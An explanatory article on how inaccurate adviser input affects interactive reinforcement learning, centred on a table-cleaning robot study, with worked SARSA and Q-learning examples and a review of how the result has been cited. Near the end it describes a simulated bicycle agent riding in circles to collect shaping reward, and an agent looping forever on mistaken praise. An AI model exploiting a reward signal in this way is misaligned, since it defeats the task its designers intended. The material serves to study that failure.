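# How small amounts of incorrect advice affect reinforcement learning

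## What is advice to a reinforcement learning agent, and in what ways can it be wrong?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. It acts, observes the result and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. This takes a great many trials, and researchers have long tried to reduce them by adding an adviser that suggests actions to the agent or judges the ones it takes. The adviser can be a person, an already trained agent, a program or a language model. Most papers on the subject call this interactive reinforcement learning. But advisers make mistakes, and *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) reports that even a small share of wrong advice can undo much of the gain in a simulated table-cleaning task. Some later experiments had different results.

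### The learner

Suppose an agent moves on a staircase with three steps. It starts every attempt, or *episode*, on the top step and can choose between two *actions*, up and down. Going down from the bottom step takes it out through a door, which ends the episode and gives a reward of 1. Going up from the top step also ends the episode, but gives no reward. All other moves give no reward either. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through a similar chain. The *state* is the step the agent is on. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and learning means improving that rule.

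A reward that arrives later usually counts for less. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by the *discount factor*, γ. With γ = 0.9, going down is worth 1 on the third step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the first. These numbers are *Q-values*. Q(s, a) is the agent's running estimate of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. The agent starts with arbitrary values, such as zero everywhere, and corrects them as it learns.

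An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would keep repeating the first thing that happened to work. The usual remedy is *epsilon-greedy* exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. Cruz and colleagues set ε to 0.1.

Two update rules recur in this literature. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. Q-learning then changes the table as follows:

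$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

SARSA, whose name spells out the sequence s, a, r, s′, a′, waits for the agent to choose its next action a′ and uses that:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in each update. Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, while SARSA values it by the action the agent actually takes.

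That difference matters when someone else helps choose the actions. Suppose the agent already has a value of 1 for going down from the third step and 0.9 for going down from the second. It goes down from the second step to the third, then follows bad advice to go up, a move it has never tried and whose value is still 0. With α = 0.3, the rate in the experiments of Cruz and colleagues, SARSA cuts the value of the earlier move, which was a good one, from 0.9 to 0.63. Q-learning leaves it at 0.9. With a table of values, Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values whoever picks the actions, provided that every action in every state keeps getting tried and that α shrinks at a suitable rate. SARSA also needs its exploration to fade away. Both guarantees concern the limit, though, and people use advisers to make learning faster.

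### What an adviser adds

While every Q-value is zero, the agent on the staircase moves at random. Until it first finds the door, three in four episodes end at the top exit, and it learns nothing from them. If it always follows a single correct recommendation, "down" on the top step, it never leaves by that exit and every episode ends at the door. Advice saves time by removing parts of the search that lead nowhere. The saving should be greater in larger tasks. The cleaning robot of Cruz and colleagues has 53 states and seven actions, and a simulated car in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) has 11,520 combinations of state and action.

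Advice comes in two forms. *Action advice*, which several of the papers call informative advice, recommends what to do next ("go down"). *Evaluative feedback* judges the action just taken ("that was right"). When there are more than two possible actions, action advice is more specific than negative feedback, which rules out one action but doesn't indicate which of the others to try.

Learners also differ in how they use advice. In *policy shaping*, advice changes which action the agent picks. Cruz and colleagues use the bluntest form, in which the recommended action replaces the agent's own. *Policy Shaping* (2013), by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, uses evaluative feedback to adjust the agent's choice more gently. Its algorithm, Advise, turns "right" and "wrong" labels into a probability for each action, multiplies it by the probability based on the agent's own experience, and rescales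 the results. Suppose experience gives going up a probability of 0.9 and going down 0.1, and one label from an adviser who is correct 80 per cent of the time favours down. The products are 0.18 for up and 0.08 for down, so after rescaling, the probability of going down rises to about 0.31, and the agent still favours up.

In *reward shaping*, the learner converts advice into extra reward, for instance +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong", and adds it to the task's own reward. There is no natural scale for this conversion, so Griffith and colleagues tried label values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for the reward-shaping method they used as a comparison, and kept whichever worked best with perfect feedback. The extra reward can also change the task itself. If an adviser praises every step down the staircase and stays silent about steps up, an agent can collect praise indefinitely by moving back and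 forth between the first and second steps, and has little reason to leave. Bignold and colleagues point to the known solution, which is to design the extra reward so that it sums to zero around any path that returns to its starting state. This prevents the loop, but an adviser giving spontaneous feedback is unlikely to meet the condition.

### Accuracy, frequency and obedience

Three probabilities describe most of the experiments. *Advice accuracy* (C) is the probability that a piece of advice is correct; both Cruz and colleagues and Griffith and colleagues call it consistency of feedback. *Advice frequency* (L) is the probability that the adviser gives advice when it could. *Obedience* (O), which Cruz and colleagues added, is the probability that the learner follows advice it receives, so an agent with O = 0 learns unassisted.

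If the three are independent, wrong advice decides a fraction

$$L \cdot O \cdot (1 - C)$$

of the agent's choices. With L = 0.25, O = 1 and C = 0.9, that is one choice in forty. Halving O halves the harm, but it discards good advice at the same rate, and the mix of right and wrong among the recommendations that the agent carries out stays exactly as it was. A fixed obedience is therefore a volume control. To filter out errors, the learner would have to obey more readily when the advice is good, and for that it needs some way of telling.

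C is harder to compare between papers than it looks. Take right-or-wrong labels first. Griffith and colleagues write Δ for the number of "right" labels on an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, and give the probability that the action is optimal, before considering any labels on other actions, as

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With C = 0.8, one net "right" label gives 0.8 and two give 0.94. With C = 0.5, the expression equals 0.5 whatever the labels, because they are no more informative than coin tosses. They therefore exclude only this value when they argue that enough feedback will eventually reveal the best action. Below 0.5, labels become useful again, at least to a learner that knows C and can reverse them.

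In the cleaning task, the adviser recommends one of seven actions. If exactly one action is right and the learner has no prior preference, each has a one in seven probability of being right. A recommendation that is correct half the time raises that probability to one in two for the recommended action, and if the errors are spread evenly over the other six, each of those drops to one in twelve. Such a recommendation provides about 0.5 bits of information. A yes-or-no label, with both answers equally likely beforehand, would have to be correct roughly 90 per cent of the time to provide as much. Advice that is 50 per cent accurate can therefore be worthless or quite informative, depending on the number of options.

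Informative advice is not always helpful. If C = 0.5, a learner that executes every recommendation will do the wrong thing half the time. That is better than choosing randomly among seven actions, but worse than what an agent would choose after learning most of the task.

C also does not measure how bad a wrong recommendation is. In the cleaning task, a wasted move carries a penalty of 0.01, while a move that makes the task impossible, such as trying to pick up one object while holding another, carries a penalty of 1 and ends the episode. Cruz and colleagues do not state how they selected the wrong action, so we can't tell from C how often the wrong advice was of each kind. "Wrong" normally means "not optimal", which is a strict standard. Bignold and colleagues note that, for their simulated car, it is easy to write rules that improve the driving but hard to write optimal ones. Where a state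 had several equally good actions, Griffith and colleagues put a small penalty on all but one of them, so that only one would count as correct.

### The kinds of error

Bignold and colleagues trace inaccurate advice to negligence, misunderstanding, latency, malice and noise in interpreting what the adviser meant. The pattern of the errors matters more for learning than their cause.

*Random slips* are errors that are independent of one another and of the state. An adviser who knows the answer occasionally gives the wrong one, but would probably be right if asked again. Asking several times and taking the majority answer therefore reduces these errors. If each label is correct with probability 0.8, the majority of five labels on the same action is correct about 94 per cent of the time.

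*Systematic errors* occur in particular states and recur on every visit. Cruz and colleagues show how they can arise. Some of the trained agents they considered as advisers had settled on one of the two routes through the cleaning task and had never visited a group of states on the other. In those states the adviser's Q-values are still the random numbers it started with, so its highest-valued action there is arbitrary, and it will recommend that same action every time. People have blind spots too, but *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (2021) predicts that human advisers will concentrate on the parts of a task they know and neglect the rest. An adviser that gives no advice where it is ignorant has a lower L and does much less damage than one that guesses.

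The staircase shows how much the pattern can matter. Take an adviser who speaks on every step and a learner who always obeys. If the adviser slips at random one time in three, the learner still reaches the door in 8 episodes out of 15. If the adviser is reliable on the second and third steps but always wrong on the first, the learner never reaches the door at all. Averaged over the three states, accuracy is two thirds in either case. (Averaged over the advice actually given, the adviser with the blind spot scores zero, because the learner never gets as far as the states where the advice is good. It is worth checking which average an experimenter has in mind.)

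*Late advice* is correct for the state the adviser saw but reaches the agent in the next state. This does no harm on the staircase, because "down" is right in every state. In the cleaning task, "clean" is right while the robot holds the sponge over a dirty part of the table. One move later, the hand is back at its home position, and following the same advice is a failure with a penalty of 1. The damage depends on how often the best action changes from one state to the next, and slowing the agent down may help more than finding a better adviser.

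*Misheard advice* is correct when the adviser gives it but is corrupted before it reaches the learner. Griffith and colleagues build their whole model on this case, assuming that the human knows the right answer and that noise in the channel garbles some of the labels. If the garbling is random, the learner faces the same problem as when the adviser makes random slips. A speech recogniser that keeps confusing "left" with "right" would produce something closer to a systematic error.

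*Deliberate deception* differs in that someone chooses where the errors go. If the staircase had a hundred steps, a deceiver who lied on only one of them could keep a fully obedient learner from ever reaching the door. Average accuracy is therefore nearly useless for describing such an adviser.

Human feedback has other quirks that are not quite errors. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* lists advisers who prefer praise to criticism or the reverse, and advisers whose idea of the goal drifts from the agent's during training.

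### Why experimenters simulate the adviser

Most of the numbers in this field come from experiments with a *simulated adviser*, a program that gives advice at each step with a set probability L. The advice is the correct action with a set probability C and a wrong action otherwise. The program needs the correct actions in advance, so Griffith and colleagues labelled the best action by hand in every state of two small video games.

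Researchers simulate advisers partly because the experiments run for more episodes than a person could sit through. Each learning curve in Griffith and colleagues averages 500 runs of 300 episodes, and Cruz and colleagues trained 100 agents for 3,000 episodes in each experiment. Anyone who tried to advise for that long would also advise differently by the end, since participants learn the task, get tired or lose interest. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes the same problems with human studies of interactive systems in general. Simulation also lets experimenters control the error rate. They cannot ask a person to be wrong exactly 5 per cent of the time, so they could not measure the effect of that error rate with a human adviser.

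How realistic the result is depends on the settings. Bignold and colleagues took their settings from an earlier trial with people, in which action advice was 94.9 per cent accurate and evaluative feedback was 48.5 per cent accurate. Feedback with that accuracy would be almost worthless if errors were equally common for good and bad actions.

A simulated adviser that swaps in wrong actions at random makes only random errors, even if its average error rate is realistic. Simulating blind spots, delays or lies requires another method, such as using a trained agent with gaps in its experience. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warned that results with simulated advisers can differ from results with people, and called for research into what causes the difference. Language models can now simulate people more realistically, but not yet faithfully. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026)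 compared simulated and real users of AI assistants in a cooking simulator, a related problem in which people receive help rather than give it. The simulated users reproduced most of the human behaviour but spoke to the assistant much more often than real users did.

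## What did Cruz and colleagues test, and what did they find?

The claim that a little bad advice does a lot of damage comes from the last experiment in a 2018 paper by Cruz and colleagues in *Connection Science*. They wanted to know which trained agents make good advisers, and they varied the accuracy of the advice only after they had chosen an adviser. Learners did about as well when 5 per cent of the advice was wrong as when all of it was correct, but when 20 per cent was wrong, they did about as well as with no adviser.

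### The table and the robot

The simulated robot stands in front of a table whose left and right sides are dirty. A cup stands on one side, and a sponge lies at a third location called home, where the robot's hand also starts. The robot has to wipe both sides, so it must move the cup. It can get an object, drop it, move its hand to any of the three locations, clean, or abort, which returns everything to the start. Each of the 53 states specifies what the hand holds, where the hand is, where the cup is and which sides are clean.

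The robot can finish the task by two routes. On the shorter one, it wipes the free side first and then moves the cup across. On the longer one, it moves the cup first and later has to move it back. In an earlier version of the task, used in *Training Agents With Interactive Reinforcement Learning and Contextual Affordances* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2016), the shortest solution takes fifteen actions. If the 2018 version also needs fifteen, a perfect episode earns 0.86, the final reward of 1 minus 0.01 for each of the fourteen earlier actions.

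A fatal mistake ends the episode with a reward of −1. The fatal mistakes are reaching for one object while holding the other, dropping the sponge anywhere but home, putting the cup down at home, and trying to clean at home or where the cup is standing. Under these rules, most states have exactly one fatal action among the seven, and none has more than three.

An unassisted agent learns slowly. In the 2016 version, it failed most episodes until about the 600th, and after 1,000 it still completed the task only about 35 per cent of the time, so an adviser has plenty of room to help.

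In the 2018 study, Cruz and colleagues trained every agent with SARSA, using a learning rate of 0.3, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The Q-values started as random numbers between 0 and 1. Each set-up had 100 agents, which trained for 3,000 episodes, although the comparisons of advice cover only the first 500. The adviser gave advice with probability L = 0.25, except where they varied L. The learning rate and discount factor came from a grid search, which tries many combinations of values, according to *Teaching Robots With Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Cruz, 2017), a doctoral thesis that contains the same study.

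### The highest scorer was not the best adviser

To find an adviser, Cruz and colleagues first trained 100 agents without help. Some, called specialists, settled on one of the two routes. Others, called polymaths, used both about equally. The researchers then compared the training records of one polymath and two specialists, one for each route.

| Agent | Total reward over 3,000 episodes | Average reward per episode | Average visits per state | Standard deviation of visits |
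|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, shorter route | 333.15 | 0.111 | 1,121 | 1,571 |
| Specialist, longer route | −535.18 | −0.178 | 1,561 | 1,629 |
| Polymath | −12.82 | −0.004 | 1,308 | 948 |

The totals understate the polymath's performance because they cover all of training, including the early episodes in which every agent fails. If the reward is about 0.8 for a success and about −1 for a failure, the short-route specialist succeeded in roughly 62 per cent of its episodes and the polymath in roughly 55 per cent.

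Cruz and colleagues then used the short-route specialist and the polymath as advisers. Learners advised by the specialist earned slightly more reward than unassisted learners and improved sooner, but after about 400 episodes the two groups performed similarly. Learners advised by the polymath improved even faster and reached a higher reward. The likely reason is that the specialist advises poorly on the longer route, and a learner that receives advice on only a quarter of its moves will still sometimes take that route.

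Cruz and colleagues conclude from this that the adviser should be the agent with the smallest standard deviation of visits across states. This rule is risky on its own, because an agent that visited states evenly but learned nothing would also satisfy it. The evidence for the rule is also thin, since it comes from one specialist and one polymath, and the long-route specialist never served as an adviser. The comparison does establish that an agent's own score is a poor guide to the quality of its advice, at least when the learner can reach states the adviser has never seen.

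Note that the specialist's blind spot did not make it harmful. Its learners still did a little better than learners with no adviser.

### Results by accuracy

The experiments on accuracy seem to have used the polymath as the adviser, though Cruz and colleagues say only that the learners had a potentially good adviser. If it was the polymath, C = 1 means that it always recommended the action it rated highest. They do not report how often that action was the best one.

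Cruz and colleagues first set L to 0.25 and combined each accuracy of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with obedience levels of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They repeated these combinations with L at 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Because the results seemed so sensitive to accuracy, they then went back to L = 0.25 and added accuracies of 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95.

Based on the visit counts in the table above, an episode lasted about 20 to 28 moves on average, depending on the agent. In a 20-move episode, an adviser with L = 0.25 makes five recommendations. The middle column below shows how many of the five are wrong on average.

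| Advice accuracy (C) | Wrong recommendations per 20 moves | Result at L = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.75 | Learners did much better if they ignored most of the advice |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | Not significantly better than no advice |
| 0.8 | 1 | Similar to no advice |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | Similar to fully correct advice |
| 1 | 0 | Much better than no advice, even at O = 0.25 |

The word "significantly" is Cruz and colleagues' own, and they report no statistical test with it. The benefit disappears somewhere between 5 and 20 per cent wrong advice, but they do not say how quickly, because they plot the curves for 0.85 and 0.9 without discussing them separately.

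With perfect advice, L = 0.25 and O = 0.25, the learner followed a recommendation on one move in sixteen, or a little more than once in an episode of 20 moves. That was enough to raise its reward far above that of the unassisted learner. With C = 0.8 and full obedience, the learner followed about four right recommendations and one wrong one per episode but did no better than the unassisted learner, so in this task it took roughly four good recommendations to make up for one bad one.

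### More advice and less obedience

Giving advice more often changed little. With perfect advice, the learners' reward rose above 0.5 at every value of L. At C = 0.75, reward fell slightly as advice became more frequent. One good recommendation per episode already brought a large gain, so further good ones probably had little to add, while each additional bad one could still do harm.

The timing of advice may matter more than the amount. In *Agent-advising Approaches in an Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (2017), Cruz, Wueppen and colleagues compared several ways of choosing when to give advice in a simulated cleaning task. An adviser that corrected the learner's mistakes did better than advisers that gave advice at random moments, gave it all early, or saved it for important states.

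Learners did best with accurate advice when they always obeyed it, but when the advice was inaccurate, those that obeyed it a quarter of the time did much better than those that always obeyed. Cruz and colleagues present low obedience as an effective way to suppress bad advice.

A learner with a fixed obedience rate ignores good and bad advice equally often. An adviser who speaks on every move to a learner that obeys a quarter of the time (L = 1, O = 0.25) is equivalent to one who speaks on a quarter of the moves to a learner that always obeys (L = 0.25, O = 1). So the finding that disobedience helps when advice is bad restates the finding that less bad advice is better. Cruz and colleagues do not report that a partly obedient learner with a poor adviser did any better than one with no adviser.

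For future work, Cruz and colleagues suggest letting the learner's obedience change during training. The learner could obey readily at the start, rely more on its own experience later, and turn back to the adviser when it enters unfamiliar states and its reward drops.

### How much the claim covers

Cruz and colleagues conclude that "even a small proportion of bad advice can considerably impoverish the learning process". They write this directly after comparing C = 0.8 with C = 0.95, which correspond to 20 per cent and 5 per cent bad advice. The learners lost very little at 5 per cent, so the conclusion holds for this task only if 20 per cent counts as small.

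Twenty per cent wrong advice can reasonably be called "a small proportion", because it affects a much smaller share of the learner's actions. With L = 0.25 and full obedience, wrong advice determines one action in twenty, right advice determines four, and the learner chooses the other fifteen itself. Bad advice on 5 per cent of moves was therefore enough to cancel the benefit of having an adviser. But many readers will take "a small proportion of bad advice" to mean that an adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time is still a problem, and the experiment showed the opposite.

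It is also unclear how much the result reflects learning. The curves show the reward learners collected during training, and Cruz and colleagues describe no point at which the adviser stopped giving advice. A wrong recommendation lowers the curve as soon as the robot follows it, even if the robot learns nothing false from it. In the extreme case, L = 1 and O = 1, the adviser chooses essentially every action. With C = 0.75, such a learner would keep making the adviser's mistakes however good its own Q-values became. To find out what the learners had learned, Cruz and colleagues would have had to test them without the adviser.

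In one of their 2016 experiments, Cruz and colleagues found that learners had performed better with an adviser than they could alone. They cut L by 5 per cent after every episode to simulate an adviser getting tired. As the advice faded, the learners at first needed more moves to finish the job, because they tried poor actions that the adviser had previously kept them away from. They needed about 25 episodes before their own knowledge made up for the lost advice.

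The study also tested only one small task, with a table of 53 states, and Cruz and colleagues leave open whether the results carry over to larger or continuous problems. They report the results on accuracy as smoothed average curves, without a table of final rewards or any measure of how much the 100 agents differed. The break-even point is near 80 per cent, but the curves are not precise enough to show whether it is 78 or 84.

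### When the adviser spoke, and what it said when it was wrong

Cruz and colleagues leave unclear two details that anyone repeating the experiment would need. One is the meaning of L. They write in some places that the adviser helps in selected episodes and in others that it helps in selected states, so L could be the chance of advice for a whole episode or for a single move.

In the 2018 study, L is probably the chance of advice on each single move, judging by the earlier papers. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2014), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback and Affordances*, describe a procedure in which the adviser can replace the learner's next action at every step. In the 2016 procedure, the program draws a random number at every step and calls on the adviser if the number is below L. The 2018 study extends the same task and doesn't mention any change in the meaning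 of L.

The other missing detail, which wrong action the adviser recommended, is harder to recover and matters more. In 2016, Cruz and colleagues had the adviser recommend the action with the lowest Q-value, after removing every action that would end in failure. A neural network trained beforehand predicted which actions would fail, using what they call "contextual affordances", meaning what the robot can do with an object in its present situation. Wrong advice in that experiment could therefore waste the learner's time but not make the episode fail.

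The 2018 study dropped this filter. If the rest of the rule stayed the same, a wrong recommendation was the action that the adviser valued least, which in most states ends the episode with a reward of −1. If the program picked at random among the six other actions, about one wrong recommendation in five would have ended the episode this way, counting every state equally. Giving wrong advice 20 per cent of the time would therefore be several times more harmful under the first rule than under the second. Cruz and colleagues say that wrong advice led to failures in many cases, which is consistent with either rule.

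### Earlier experiments on the same task

The filter makes the earlier papers useful for comparison. In the 2014 experiment the advice was always correct, so it can only show how much an adviser helps at best. Learners with and without an adviser both had the filter, so neither group could fail. With L = 0.3, learners with an adviser needed 2,613 actions in total to finish their first 49 episodes, while learners without one needed 5,450.

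In 2016, Cruz and colleagues varied the adviser's accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9, with L = 0.5. Advice that was right only half the time could still help, mostly early in training. Advice that was right less than half the time slowed learning, though the robot still learned the task eventually. But at every accuracy tested, the final reward was lower than the unassisted learner's, as one would expect if a learner that already knows the task keeps following advice that is sometimes wrong.

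The break-even accuracy was about 50 per cent in 2016 and about 80 per cent in 2018, for nearly the same robot and table, even though the adviser spoke twice as often in 2016. The most obvious difference is that a wrong recommendation could end the episode in 2018 but not in 2016. This suggests that the tolerable share of bad advice depends heavily on the consequences of a single mistake. The experiments also differ in other ways, including how the authors judged success, and nobody has run the two versions side by side.

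An experiment with spoken advice, described in Cruz's thesis, had a similar result. An artificial adviser played recorded instructions to the robot, which had to recognise them through a microphone. The seven kinds of advice had 33 phrasings in total, such as "take the sponge" and "lift the sponge". From a metre away, the robot misheard 3 per cent of the sentences with the best of five microphones and 30 per cent with the worst. Learners finished the job in fewer moves with either of these microphones than without advice, with no significant difference between the two.

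Thirty per cent is more than the share of errors that cancelled the benefit in 2018, but the robot again had the filter and ignored any instruction that would have led to failure. A misheard sentence could also still lead to the right action, since several phrasings have the same meaning. The adviser's stated accuracy was 0.9, but in the procedure that Cruz gives, it stays silent in the remaining 10 per cent of cases instead of recommending something wrong, so all the errors came from the speech recognition. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning through Speech Guidance in a Domestic Scenario*, an earlier paper by Cruz, Twiefel and colleagues, describes the spoken-advice system as robust against wrong instructions.

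The same research group reported that its learners were robust to wrong advice and also that a small proportion of wrong advice could do considerable harm, though only the finding of harm became a standard citation. The two findings are compatible because the learners in the speech experiment could not carry out a fatal mistake.

### How later papers repeated it

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, Moreira, Rivas, Cruz and colleagues (2020) cite the 2018 study when they say that inconsistent advice may be "very detrimental", and add that a learner may do better alone when the advice's accuracy is low. Their own experiment did not vary accuracy. A simulated robot arm learned from camera images to sort objects by colour and shape, and an adviser chose the arm's actions for 100 consecutive steps before the main training began.

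One of their human advisers nevertheless provides a small piece of evidence, which doesn't favour the claim. This person's early advice was wrong, and the robot earned less at first. By the end of training, its total reward was 561, compared with 266 for the unassisted robot and 630 for a robot whose adviser gave almost perfect early advice. The robot therefore recovered from a bad start and kept most of the benefit of advice. These are individual runs that Cruz and colleagues picked as examples, and the advice was brief, so they prove little about the effect of accuracy in general.

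Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) go further in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, writing that earlier work has shown that "even a small amount of incorrect advice may be quite detrimental". They did not test this in their trial, in which people advised a simulated car. They also say that wrong advice had no long-term impact in their set-up, because the agent used each recommendation once and did not store it. The robot in the 2018 study used advice the same way, so by that reasoning the damage there should have been temporary too.

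Bignold and colleagues cite two papers for the statement. One is the 2018 study, and the other is *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021), a three-page conference paper by Taylor Kessler Faulkner and Andrea Thomaz. The 2021 paper presents algorithms for learning from people who are inattentive or mistaken, including one that estimates which actions in which states are receiving incorrect feedback. Its abstract says that people can misunderstand tasks, but reports no measurement of how much a small share of errors harms learning.

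In a longer paper on the same problem, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz simulated a robot that had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, with an adviser who judged each action as good or bad. They varied the share of states in which this feedback was correct from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20, so the smallest error rate above zero was 20 per cent. The errors were tied to particular states. They were testing an algorithm that uses the task's own reward to learn when to keep, discard or reverse a judgement. The results show that such filtering can help when the learner does not know how reliable its adviser is, but they don't show whether a few errors are harmful.

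Both citations therefore trace back to one experiment that compared low error rates. Cruz is an author of that study and of both later papers that repeat its conclusion. By the end of 2026, there seems to have been no independent replication of the table-cleaning result, and no version that specifies how the adviser picks its wrong actions.

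## Why can a few wrong recommendations cost so much?

In the table-cleaning task, one wrong recommendation cancelled the benefit of about four right ones. This is partly because a wrong move can end the episode and waste all the good moves before it. It can also lower the learner's estimate of good moves. When a learner converts feedback into reward, a wrong judgement can make some useless behaviour earn more reward than finishing the task.

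### Surviving an episode

Wrong advice decides a fraction w = L × O × (1 − C) of the learner's moves. Suppose that a fraction f of those wrong moves ends the episode. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through H moves without a fatal one is

$$(1 - wf)^{H}$$

The 2018 experiment used L = 0.25 and O = 1, and we assume here that H = 20 and f = 0.5. The value of f is a guess, because it depends on how the adviser picked its wrong actions, and it could be anywhere from about 0.2 to nearly 1. With these numbers, the learner survives 88 per cent of episodes at C = 0.95, 60 per cent at C = 0.8 and 53 per cent at C = 0.75. Lowering accuracy from 95 to 80 per cent therefore makes the learner fail in 28 more episodes out of every hundred. In each of these, it receives −1 or slightly less instead of a possible reward of about 0.86, so the average reward falls by about half a point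 per episode.

So far the formula agrees reasonably well with what Cruz and colleagues found, but it does badly when the adviser speaks on every move. With L = 1 and C = 0.75, it predicts a survival rate of 7 per cent and an average reward of roughly −0.9, but in the experiment the reward only fell slightly as advice became more frequent. A smaller f doesn't fix this. At f = 0.2, predicted survival still drops from 78 per cent at L = 0.25 to 36 per cent at L = 1.

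The formula leaves out the learner's own mistakes. Every recommendation replaces a move that the learner would have chosen itself, and that move might have been fatal too. If the learner's own moves are fatal with probability e, then for a fully obedient learner the risk on each move is

$$(1-L)\,e + L\,(1-C)\,f$$

More advice lowers this risk if (1 − C)f is smaller than e and raises it if it is larger, so the break-even accuracy is 1 − e/f. In the cleaning task, a random action is fatal about 18 per cent of the time, counting all states equally. A learner that already knows every fatal action but still explores with ε = 0.1 makes a fatal move about 1.8 per cent of the time.

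| Share of wrong recommendations that are fatal (f) | Break-even accuracy for a beginner moving at random | Break-even accuracy for a trained learner that still explores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

An adviser who is right 75 per cent of the time, with f = 0.5, therefore protects a beginner but endangers a trained learner. The comparison in the 2018 study covers the first 500 episodes, when the learners were progressing from beginner towards trained, so the two effects may have largely cancelled out. This would explain the slight fall, but it is hard to confirm because Cruz and colleagues published reward curves but no counts of failed episodes. It would also mean that the break-even point near 80 per cent is an average over different stages of learning, and would have been higher if they had compared the learners later.

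The table counts only failures. Correct advice also moves the learner towards the goal, which a beginner would otherwise take a long time to find, so the true break-even accuracy for beginners is probably lower.

### Wrong values for good moves

A fatal move can also damage what the learner has already learned. Suppose the learner makes a good move and arrives in a state where the right action is worth 0.9 and a fatal one is worth −1. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore discounting and the small cost of each move. An adviser with L = 0.25 and C = 0.75, whose wrong recommendations are all fatal, forces the fatal action on an obedient learner 6.25 per cent of the time. SARSA values the earlier move by whatever the learner does next, so its average target for that move is

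$$0.9375 \times 0.9 + 0.0625 \times (-1) \approx 0.78$$

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, so its target stays at 0.9.

A drop in value from 0.9 to 0.78 does harm only if it changes how the actions rank. Suppose there is also a detour with a value of 0.8, through states where no single move is fatal. SARSA now ranks the detour above the better route.

A single bad recommendation can change a SARSA learner's estimates more than the average effect does. With a learning rate of 0.3, one forced fatal move lowers the estimate for the earlier move from 0.9 to 0.33, and the estimate needs five tries without an accident to rise above 0.8 again. Those tries are rare because the learner now prefers the detour to the good route. With ε = 0.1 and seven actions, it tries any particular rejected action about once in 70 visits to the state, so five tries take about 350 visits.

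SARSA's value of 0.78 correctly estimates what the move is worth to an agent whose adviser keeps interfering, and it becomes wrong only when the adviser leaves. The cliff walk, a standard teaching example, shows the same effect without an adviser. An agent has to cross a grid beside a cliff, and its random exploratory moves sometimes take it over the edge. SARSA learns to walk well away from the edge. Q-learning learns the shorter path along the edge, which is the best path for an agent that makes no random moves, but it falls more often during training.

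The losses also build up along the route. If every move carries the same 6.25 per cent risk of a forced failure, the value of a correct route is 0.9 at its end but about zero ten moves earlier.

Discounting makes early moves even more vulnerable to wrong advice. With γ = 0.9, a perfect fifteen-move episode in the cleaning task is worth only about 0.15 at the first move, because the final reward is so far away. A fatal first move is worth −1. Offsetting one such failure therefore takes between six and seven perfect episodes, even though the undiscounted rewards, 0.86 and −1, are almost equal in size.

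Q-learning avoids the false values, but wrong advice still ends the episode, so the reward during training is just as low. The learner also gets less practice with the later part of the task. If only 53 per cent of episodes survive 20 moves, the states near the goal get about half the visits they would have had, and knowledge of the final reward can only spread backwards from episodes that reach it.

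The learner at least learns that the recommended action was bad. But an agent that obeys every recommendation can't use this knowledge, because it will take the same fatal action the next time the adviser suggests it.

### When feedback becomes reward

Evaluative feedback can also do harm if the learner treats it as reward. The best-known example is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which used a version of SARSA to teach a simulated bicycle to balance and then to ride to a goal. The first experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap, it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

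The loop came from the way the rewards added up. Each reward was defensible on its own, since riding towards the goal is good, and no human adviser made a mistake here. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of seminar slides, reduces the problem to a row of states where each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move to the right, a move right earns 2 and a move left still earns −1. Each round trip therefore earns 1, so without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth forever will eventually collect more than the reward for reaching the goal.

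Wrong judgements make such loops easier to create. In the staircase example, leaving by the door on the bottom step gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. An adviser might give +1 for every step down and −1 for every step up, except that it always gives +1 for going up from the bottom step. It would be right about five of the six possible moves. An agent on the bottom step gets 2 if it leaves, 1 from the adviser and 1 for the door. If it instead keeps moving between the bottom step and the one above, it gets 1 on every move, for a discounted total of 10. Because of this one mistake, never leaving is worth five times as much as leaving.

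If the adviser made the same proportion of errors at random, there would be no such loop. When each label is correct with probability C, random reversals multiply the average label by 2C − 1. With five labels in six correct, the average feedback is +0.67 for a step down and −0.67 for a step up, which is weaker but still correct on average. The learner will need more visits to average out the noise. The damage in the first case occurs because the error is in the same place each time.

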